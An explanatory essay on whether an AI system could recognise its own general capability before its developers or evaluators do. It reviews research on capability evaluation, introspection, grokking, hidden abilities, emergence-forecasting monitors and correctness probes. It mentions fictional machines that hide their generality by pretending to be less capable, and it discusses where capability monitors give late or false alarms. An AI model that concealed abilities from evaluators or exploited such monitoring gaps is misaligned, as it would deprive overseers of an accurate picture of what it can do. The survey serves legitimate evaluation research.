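# Could an AI system recognise its own general capability before humans do?

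## What it would mean for an AI system to recognise its own general capability

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce prose, computer code and actions in software by training on very large amounts of text and practising tasks with checkable answers. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, rather than specifying its abilities in advance. They mostly use benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme), and they also let outside organisations examine the model. General capability means competence at or near human level across most kinds of intellectual task. A system that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Claims of AGI are increasingly common, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out, but there is little agreement on what AGI is.

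Testing takes time and covers only part of what a model can do, so a model can have an ability for a while before any human has established it. This interval is the verification lag. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) noted that large models often have capabilities their designers do not realise at first, and that some are discovered only after release. The system takes part in everything it does during the interval, so it could in principle be the first to reach a sound judgement that its ability is general.

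Suppose a model is in its last weeks of training. Its developer has tuned it on programming and mathematics and plans to test it next month. Meanwhile, staff use it for other jobs, such as finding the weak clause in a lease or planning a chemistry experiment, but don't compare notes. The software around the model keeps a file of past jobs. When idle, the model sets itself unfamiliar kinds of problems, attempts them, and checks its answers against whatever it can find. By the time the official tests begin, the file holds several thousand results across two hundred kinds of work, with a pass rate close to a competent professional's, and the model has started to accept jobs it used to decline. If those results are sound, the model recognised its general capability before its developer did. The main difficulty is establishing whether they are sound.

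### From ability to confirmation

Five things are easily confused: an AI system having an ability, carrying an internal signal of it, judging that it has the ability, saying so, and having humans confirm it.

Whether a system has an ability depends on what it would do, even if nobody has asked it to. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat the rest (the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software) as background conditions. A capable model can therefore fail when those conditions are poor. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing time needed to make a system show an ability it has. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting,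 or steering the model's internal state, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. Its formal condition is E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, where m scores model M on question q under prompt p. The average score over a range of questions and prompts has to stay clearly above a baseline τ, and small rewordings must not destroy it. A single answer, right or wrong, therefore does not settle whether a model has a capability.

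While a model works on a task, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which may carry information about whether the attempt is going well. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one particular thing from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Recognition here means that the system has a well-founded and stable judgement about its own ability, and that this judgement guides which jobs it accepts, when it asks for help and how much it checks its work. This definition does not require consciousness.

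Claiming general capability is easier than recognising it. In July 2024 the philosopher Holly Lewis built a character on Butterflies, a social app for chatbots, and set it to apply existentialism to itself. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that within hours the bot was posing as a malevolent AGI with plans to destroy cities, although it could not correctly print "hello world" in Python. When she pointed this out, it did not treat the correction as evidence. The bot claimed general capability without the ability, the judgement or, presumably, any signal to support the claim. A capable system may also make no claim, because nobody asks or because its training discourages the subject.

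Humans confirm what an AI system can do, and developers rely on this when they defend the safety of their systems in structured arguments called safety cases. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many safety cases assume that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot do harm with it. If a system had correctly identified an ability in itself that the tests had missed, that assumption would be false until the evaluators learned of the ability.

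Researchers also use "self-recognition" to mean a different skill, identifying one's own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this skill. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a text, and accuracy rarely beat chance. A model could fail this test and still know which tasks it can do.

### Readings about oneself and conclusions about oneself

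Lewis uses the term autoreflection for a capacity with four parts. The system identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it, can describe some of its own architecture or limits, draws conclusions about its own state from those observations, and acts on the conclusions and takes in what happens next. Lewis illustrates this by contrasting a thermometer that only sends a reading of 45°C to a phone with an imaginary one that compares the reading with other information about its situation. Because it is midnight in winter, after snow, the imaginary thermometer rules out sunlight and infers that something unusual is heating the room. It then queries the smoke detector, revises its first estimate and shields its own casing.

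On her account, a model that merely predicts its own accuracy has not met this standard. The standard may be stricter than some purposes need, but it fits general capability well, because a hundred good forecasts about separate tasks do not by themselves amount to a judgement that one's ability is general. The system still has to draw that conclusion, and it needs a norm to judge itself against. *The next question after Turing's question* (2025) draws on the psychologists Flavell and Zimmerman to describe self-assessment as monitoring one's actions, comparing them with a norm, and adjusting. For general capability, the norm is human performance. A system's activations may indicate that an answer is probably right, but the system has to learn from another source how a competent lawyer or chemist would have done on the same problem.

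To recognise its own general capability, a system may need what philosophers call privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use but an outside observer with the same visible evidence cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't require privileged access for introspection. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They found that a model could correctly name its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, after writing a sentence.

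*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) sets a harder test. A model with privileged access should name its own temperature more accurately than a different model that sees the same prompt and the same sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model's reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature, so they relied on cues available to anyone.

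Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would keep the word "introspection" for access to internal states, and use "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about how a model would behave. His criteria, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets them out, are demanding:

- the report is accurate;
- it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report;
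- the influence stays internal and does not run through text the model has already written;
- the report comes from a representation of the state, as opposed to a direct translation of the state into words.

The last of these is the thermometer distinction again, applied to a single moment of processing.

General capability is a fact of Lindsey's other kind, because it concerns what a system would manage across many tasks, most of which it is not currently doing. Lewis borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that fits general capability better than the hunger example does. Someone swallows a pill that either does nothing or takes away the power of speech. Swallowing it feels the same in both cases, so they can find out which pill they took only by trying to speak. If ability is like this, a system could learn that it is generally capable without introspection, by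 trying tasks and keeping the results. But anyone who holds the logs could, in principle, see the same results, so the system's lead would come from how many results it collected and how fast, not from any special access to itself.

### The argument that a system could know first

Put as strongly as it will go, the argument runs:

1. A system takes part in every task it does, while evaluators see samples.
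2. Its internal states carry evidence of its competence, some of which does not show in its answers.
3. It can set itself tests, attempt them and mark them faster than people can build tests.
4. It can combine the results into an overall judgement.
5. People need longer, because they must design tests, obtain access and agree on what the results mean.

So a system could hold a well-founded judgement that its ability is general before people have established the same thing.

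Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, but parts of it exist in several places. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) lists questions about capability that one might train a model to answer, including whether it could perform a given task in a given environment and how its abilities would change with internet access. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) comes closest to the step from many results to one judgement. Its method prompts a "scientist" model to write an overall summary of a "subject" model's capabilities from a large collection of tasks. In a FutureTimeline forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a commenter suggested comparing a model's reports of uncertainty with its internal dynamics, and added that a self-aware model would know its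 own weak points. Elsewhere online, the idea mostly appears in stories where a machine becomes general before its makers notice and then pretends to be less capable, but the stories don't explain how this would happen.

Contributors to AI alignment forums have debated the claim that outward behaviour alone cannot distinguish a weak general intelligence from a very good system that falls short of one. A critic of the claim replied that good tests should be possible. For example, researchers could remove a whole scientific field from the training data and see whether the model can reinvent it from the problems that gave rise to it. If the claim is right, humans will be slow to verify general capability. But a system that judges itself by its own results also relies on outward behaviour, so the same ambiguity would slow it too.

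Some of the premises are weaker than others. Taking part in every task gives an AI system less of an advantage than it might seem, because the system doesn't necessarily remember those tasks. In the agent frameworks that Lewis describes, identity and memory are stored in editable files that the software loads each time the agent starts. The main memory file is a compressed history, often compressed by the agent itself. A model that serves a million conversations has no combined record of them unless someone builds one. The developer, who has the complete logs, may be better placed to see the pattern.

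The evidence that AI systems have inner signals they can use is mixed, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access generally as mixed too. It cites Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found that it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. However, models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Training a model to report on itself can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning produced "causal bypass", in which the report does not depend on the signal it is supposed to describe. Intervening on the signal during training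 fixed this in the experiments. A developer who skipped that step could end up with a system whose self-reports look good but do not depend on its internal signals.

Being able to test itself quickly helps an AI system only if the tests measure the right thing. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin claims that he can spot forged Ming vases, but the examiner shows him Yuan vases. His score bears on the claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. A model that writes its own tests may test the wrong skill without any sign that it has done so, and may then mark the answers with the same blind spot. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon et al., 2024) warns against relying on the target of analysis to verify itself. It suggests letting a model expand a set of objectively verifiable characteristics and leaving the checking to something external. *Self-Referential Introspection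 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews self-improving systems and finds that the internal feedback loop is the main bottleneck and that even the most sophisticated systems depend on external benchmarks. The problem is less serious where a computer can check the answer outright, as with code that must pass a test suite. It is most serious in fields such as history or management, which a claim of generality must also cover.

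The premise that people are slow is the best supported of the five. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testing before release depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, that testers have little time and limited access, and that models have outgrown the cyber benchmarks. Evaluation is hard even under good conditions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that evaluators must cover routes to harm that they have not considered but the system might find. But human slowness supports the argument only if the system can gather evidence faster or can justifiably reach a conclusion with less of it. If people require results from two hundred kinds of work before they accept that a system is general, a system with equally high standards needs them too. A system that settles for twenty is guessing, so it does not know that it is general even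 if it turns out to be right.

### Before which humans?

"Before humans" can mean before the developer knows, before outside evaluators have confirmed it, or before there is general agreement.

It is harder for an AI system to recognise its own general capability before its developer does than before other people do. A developer holds the model's parameters and logs, can train probes on its activations, and can run as many copies as its computers allow. The system can recognise its capability first only if the developer has not looked for it, has used poor elicitation methods, or has tested the wrong tasks.

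Outside evaluators have much less information than developers, so a system could easily recognise its own general capability before those evaluators do. But its developer could too, and if the developer already knows, the system's own recognition adds little to what humans could have learned by asking the company. *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, discussed this situation when the phrase was attached to OpenAI. It objected that outsiders had neither a shared concept of AGI nor the means to check the claim.

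Being ahead of general agreement is easy, perhaps too easy to mean much. As long as people disagree about what AGI is, any system that reached it would be ahead of a consensus that might take years to form, or might never form.

### Measuring whether a system knows what it can do

Researchers measure how well a model knows its own abilities by asking it for the probability that it will succeed at a task and comparing the forecast with the result. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses "overconfidence" to mean the average predicted success rate minus the actual one, when the difference is positive. Discrimination is the model's ability to tell tasks it can solve from those it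 can't, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solves received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

If a system predicts a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves five, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The AUROC compares the prediction for each solved task with the prediction for each failed one, which makes 25 pairs. Every pair is a tie and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12.5/25, or 0.5. This means the predictions contain no information about which tasks the system could do. Other forecasts for the same ten tasks could score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

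| Predictions for the same ten tasks | Average prediction | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 90% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| 95% for the five solved, 85% for the five failed | 90% | 40 points | 1 |
| 50% for every task | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |

The system in the middle row ranks its tasks perfectly by how likely it is to succeed, but its estimates are all too high. An outsider with a record of its results could correct them. The system in the bottom row estimates its average success rate exactly, but it cannot tell which tasks it is more likely to succeed at.

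Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict, before attempting a task, whether they would succeed. This is the harder case, and the more relevant one for a system deciding what to take on. Every model tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later systems have since surpassed them.

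Neither measure amounts to recognition, and overconfidence can be very misleading when the system is improving. Suppose the model that always predicts 90% improves from solving 50% of tasks to solving 90%. Its overconfidence drops from 40 points to zero, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Its forecasts have become accurate on average because its success rate rose to match them, even though it has learned nothing about itself.

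## Signals of generalisation that appear during training

A system cannot recognise an ability before some evidence of it exists, and the earliest evidence arises during training. Developers usually track training with two scores. The training score measures how well the model does on examples it has learned from, and the test score measures how well it does on examples they kept back. Small networks can learn something that carries over to new examples even while the training score is high and the test score stays flat, a pattern that would naturally suggest they have only memorised their training examples.

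### How a rule can form behind a flat test score

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the network design behind most language models) to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network saw half of the table, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. Within 1,000 training steps it was almost perfect on the entries it had seen. On the other entries it made hardly any progress until about step 100,000, and it became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data, and with larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more closely together.

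Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network before it generalises. For their main task, they trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

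The finished network adds by rotation. Picture a dial with 113 positions. If you turn it by a and then by b, it points to a + b, and going past the top takes care of the wrapping. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113 sets how far the dial turns for each unit. The network then scores each candidate answer c with roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main run. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer may score high on one dial but scores low on others that turn at different speeds, so its total is lower.

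Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could check how much of the rule the network had learned at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures based on loss, a measure of error. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the network learns the rule. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when the researchers remove those frequencies. It rises as the network starts to rely on the rule even for sums it had memorised.

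| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the test loss gave no sign that the rule was forming. Test performance jumped during cleanup, when weight decay, a training pressure that keeps shrinking the network's parameters, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Their explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising.

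Nanda and colleagues could define these two progress measures only after they knew the finished algorithm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically obtain such measures this way. Even if a network could inspect itself at epoch 5,000, it could not identify which five frequencies mattered. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures apply to one task and cannot predict when the jump will happen.

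It is also unclear how common grokking is outside small experiments. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in large-scale training the test curve typically follows the training curve closely, and that grokking often looks less striking when loss is plotted instead of accuracy. But the choice of plot can't explain the modular addition result, because test loss also stayed flat while the circuit formed.

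### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

A test score can also stay flat because the tester is prompting the model in the wrong way. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, a combination the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced the right image almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed.

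Park and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting the component inside the model that represents a feature, such as "blue", and exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Both methods worked consistently from about step 6,000, so for some 2,000 steps the models had an ability that normal prompting did not reveal. In runs where normal prompts eventually worked, the researchers also put the part of the finished model that processes the prompt into earlier copies of the model, which then produced correct images from about the same step. This suggests that the last stage of training mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

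With photographs of faces, interventions on the model's internal state began to produce images of women wearing hats at around step 500,000, but normal prompts still did not produce them after 2 million steps. The ability was latent rather than absent, in the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

The hidden ability also appeared suddenly, whereas the addition circuit grew gradually. None of the methods could produce small blue circles until about step 6,000, when all of them began to work. The work supports the idea that a verification lag can begin during training, though the evidence comes mostly from synthetic pictures and very simple concepts. It doesn't show that the models recognised the ability before humans did, because the researchers discovered it by intervening while the models were still producing the wrong image.

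### Looking for the same thing in language models

A language model usually reads its large, varied training text about once, so it has no single table to memorise or test to pass. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking under these conditions in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They used ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For groups of training texts, they compared when the model's error settled with when it began to answer related benchmark questions correctly.

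The benchmark gains came later, after a delay that differed between groups. Mathematics and coding needed many more memorised examples than common-sense questions did, and groups that the model memorised later also took longer to produce gains. Li and colleagues call this local grokking. They found no moment at which the whole model switched from memorising to generalising, so a training run may have no single event from which anyone could notice general capability emerging.

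Li and colleagues found a signal inside OLMoE that tracked generalisation during training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Early in training, these routes are close to random. As the model starts to generalise, related texts take more similar routes, and each route becomes smoother from layer to layer. These changes correlated strongly with benchmark results, and Li and colleagues could measure them on training data with almost no extra computation. They propose that developers use the method to monitor generalisation without repeated benchmark tests.

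*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It separates test sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not. If the model masters the first group well before the second, researchers can look for internal changes during the delay.

Unlike restricted loss, the routing measures don't require anyone to know the finished algorithm. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested another measure with this advantage on a small recurrent network that predicted the next step of a time series. They call it causal emergence:

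Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_i I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1})

V is a compact summary of the network's state, each Y^i is one of its units, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Ψ is high when the summary predicts its own future better than the separate units do, just as the centre of a flock can be a better guide to its direction than the individual birds are. During training, the network's prediction error fell steadily while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose, so the error alone would not have revealed the change in Ψ. Networks with more of this structure predicted unfamiliar dynamical systems better.

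### Forecasting when an ability will arrive

A measure that tracks generalisation is useful as an alarm only if it goes off before an ability appears and stays silent when the ability is not coming. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested both conditions on small language models. The ability was induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, if "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, the model should predict "B". Induction depends on a simpler component called a previous-token head, which links each word to the one before it. Another component can then use those links to look up what followed the earlier "A". Howe's alarm went off when the strength of the links passed a fixed threshold.

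Howe trained 30 copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. The runs acquired induction in almost the same order as their alarms (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. Howe then used half of the runs to set a forecast interval, typically 300 steps wide, which contained the true time of emergence in all 15 of the other runs.

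To measure false alarms, Howe built 33 control runs in which induction could not form. Some trained on text without repetition, where induction is not useful, and others used models with only one layer, which is too few for induction. In the first set of experiments, none of the control runs set off the alarm. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which attending to the previous word was useful in itself, and all ten control runs produced false alarms.

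To address this, Howe also required an early rise in copying in the model's output at the same time. The combined alarm gave no false alarms across the 33 controls and a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the trap language. The more reliable alarm therefore depended partly on the model's behaviour. The lack of false alarms does not establish that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the 33 runs were independent samples, an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a one in twenty chance of giving none.

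Several parts of the method did not transfer between settings:

- The 975-step gap held up in a wider model and in a new artificial language, but it more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. A proportional rule worked better, with induction arriving at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. An alarm at step 5,000 would put it near step 5,950, within a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a further blind test.
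- In separate grokking experiments, thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work for recognising handwritten digits, or the other way round.
- Monitors tuned to give few false alarms under one training recipe lost their warning time when the recipe changed.
- One probe needed no labelled examples and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed when Howe tried to confirm the result, because it had mostly been detecting the experimental intervention.

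The probe's failure is a reason to be cautious about general-purpose measures such as causal emergence, which would need to pass similar controls before anyone relied on them as warnings. Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and a laboratory that trains one very large model has no blocked copies to compare it with.

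A monitor can also detect a change well without giving advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) concerns a different kind of change, in which further training on a narrow task causes a model to misbehave more broadly. In 24 runs, both the monitor's prediction and the actual misbehaviour crossed a danger threshold. The alarm came at the same time as the misbehaviour in 16 runs, before it in four and after it in four, so the median warning was zero steps.

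### Timing that varies by chance, and faint early traces

Howe's 30 runs acquired induction within a fairly narrow window, but the random seed can make a larger difference. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the models succeeded at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

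The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Changing just 16 attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier words) recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that the earlier checkpoint had a hidden ability, because the researchers supplied part of the solution from the later one. The earlier model could not have done this itself. The tasks were also elementary and the models small by current standards.

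If timing depends on the seed, a model's size and training plan are not enough to predict when an ability will arrive. Someone also has to watch that particular run. This is consistent with Howe, who based forecasts on what was happening inside each run.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for a fainter signal: information about an answer inside a model that cannot yet give that answer. The 30-million-parameter model had a recurrent-depth design, so it passed each question through the same layers several times. It learned to follow chains of relations in an artificial world. A three-step question might be who employs the sister of someone's neighbour.

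With questions in English-like sentences, the model needed 13,055 epochs to master three-step chains, then only eight more to master four-step chains. During those 13,055 epochs, it never answered more than 3 of 40 unseen four-step questions correctly, and by the end it answered none. Its behaviour did not indicate how quickly it would learn the next skill. Lam-Muir does not conclude that the model had the skill all along, since the slow first stage and the quick second one could have other explanations.

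Lam-Muir also trained a probe to identify the right answer from the model's internal state on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. With 40 possible answers, uniform guessing would score 2.5%, and a baseline using answer frequencies scored 4.8%. The probe scored 5.6%, less than one extra correct answer per hundred questions over that baseline. The result was clearer when the questions used symbols instead of sentences, with the probe scoring 10.2% against a baseline of 4.6%. The internal state therefore contained some information about the answer before the model answered correctly, whether or not the model used it. Lam-Muir couldn't establish whether the signal grew stronger during training, because questions left the sample once the model answered them correctly, so the sample changed as the model improved.

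### Who can read these signals

In all of these studies, people read the signals from outside the model. A deployed model has no access to its own training curves. During training, a separate program calculates the loss, adjusts the model's parameters and writes the figures to a log. The log isn't part of the text the model learns from, and the finished model has only the final parameters, with no record of how they changed. The model may carry signals about the question it is currently answering, but these concern a single answer, not the course of its training. Training signals can therefore help the developer recognise generalisation early, but they don't help the deployed model do so.

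An AI agent that runs training jobs is in a different position, and AI agents already do part of the research at some laboratories. Howe's recipe gives a good idea of what such an agent would need in order to see an ability coming:

- frequent logs of the model's internal activity as well as its loss, together with the saved checkpoints;
- permission to experiment on those checkpoints, for instance by removing components or intervening on activations;
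- enough computing time to train several copies with different seeds, and others in which the ability cannot form;
- knowledge of a precursor for the ability in question.

A laboratory could give an agent the first three, as it does its staff. The fourth depends on research that nobody has done for most abilities.

The agent could well be the first to notice all four signals, because it can examine each checkpoint as soon as it appears, whereas a busy team may look at the results once a day. But the agent would usually be running on an existing model while supervising the training of its replacement, so it would learn what the replacement can do. To recognise its own ability, it would have to run on the model in training, perhaps by switching to each new checkpoint, and keep its notes from one checkpoint to the next. Even then, its developer could read the same logs.

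### Why one skill's signal says little about general capability

Most of these experiments test a much narrower kind of generalisation than general capability involves. The network that learned modular addition was tested on new sums of the same kind. Park and colleagues' image generators had to combine a familiar size with a familiar colour. Rajpal and Goodman went further by testing on dynamical systems absent from training, but the task was still to predict the next step. Cross-domain generalisation means success on different kinds of task, so a strong previous-token head is no evidence that a model can plan a chemistry experiment.

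An agent might try to combine many narrow signals, one for each kind of work. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would have to, because different domains had different delays. If it had two hundred such monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit Howe used when choosing forecasters, a model with none of the two hundred abilities would still set off ten alarms on average. The agent would also have to keep checking after an alarm had proved correct, because abilities can fade. Howe found that one of the smaller Pythia models partly lost its capacity for induction late in training.

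Training logs also lack the human baseline needed to judge general capability. A falling restricted loss shows that a network is getting closer to the rule for addition, but no training curve records how well a competent lawyer reviews a lease.

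## Signals inside a model that it is about to succeed

A model's activations, unlike its training logs, are present while it works on a question. If they carry a signal, before the model writes anything, that its answer will be right, the model could in principle use that signal to decide which tasks to take on. To help the model recognise its own general capability, the signal would also have to work across different kinds of task.

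### Reading the signal before the answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They built their probe as follows:

1. Give the model a question and record the residual stream at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.
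2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. After thousands of questions, average the recordings from the questions the model got right (μ_true) and, separately, from those it got wrong (μ_false).
4. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false.
5. For a new question with recording h, calculate how far h lies along that direction:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

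Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). A new question with the recording (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second number doesn't affect the score, because its average was the same in both groups.

The score is not a probability, so it can be tested for discrimination but not for calibration. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe only on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only the text of each question. The table gives the AUROC range across the six models.

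| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training subject) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. But the classifier lost much of its accuracy on new subjects, while the probe's accuracy mostly held. This suggests that the probe detects something about the model, not just which kinds of question tend to be hard. The probe needed only 160 marked questions to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. In most cases, the probe also beat the models' stated confidence.

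The probe may largely be measuring familiarity. When Mistral 7B, one of the six models, gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high but was wrong by ten years. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Masked by Consensus*, that a question's names and nouns alone accounted for much of a probe's success on factual questions. They also cite Chi and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states look the same whether the association it recalls is right or wrong. A familiarity signal would help a model decline questions about obscure people, but it would not warn the model about something it had learned incorrectly.

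### From one domain to another

The probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so its failure on word problems is not a general failure with numbers. A word problem takes several steps, and the recording is made before the model has done any of them, which may be why the trivia direction is such a poor predictor of success on these problems. More trivia examples did not help. Probes trained on a single subject did reasonably well on that subject, but the directions they learned were mostly unrelated. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were similar to each other and to the trivia direction.

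In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. Across three sets of maths problems, the probe for a small model specialised in maths had an average AUROC of 0.84. On programming, the best result was 0.91, for a model that solved only 14% of the problems. However, a baseline using only the words in each programming problem reached 0.86, so the model's activations added fairly little. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and did not test whether a maths probe works on code.

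The lack of transfer matters for general capability because a probe that needs marked answers from a field before it works there cannot provide the first evidence that the model is competent in that field. The marked answers already provide it. Only a probe that works in a field it was not trained on could do that. So far, the evidence for such transfer mostly covers short factual questions, and nobody has shown that one direction in a model's activations predicts success on leases, chemistry experiments and software alike.

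A model may have better information once it has drafted an answer. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) trained a detector on questions that require several facts and tested it on three sets of single-fact questions. When no reference text was provided, its AUROC on Qwen3.5-9B was 0.81 to 0.92. Most of the usable signal was in the part of the text containing the answer, rather than in the question. These figures come from different models and questions, so they do not show exactly how much drafting adds, but they suggest that a system deciding whether to take a job should attempt part of it first. All of these questions were also factual, so the results do not show whether the signals transfer to other kinds of task.

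### Hard for people and hard for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared difficulty for students with difficulty for models, using about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Each problem had a rating based on how well students did on it, calculated much like a chess rating. The researchers had models attempt each problem many times and recorded each model's success rate. They then trained one set of probes to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's own success rate.

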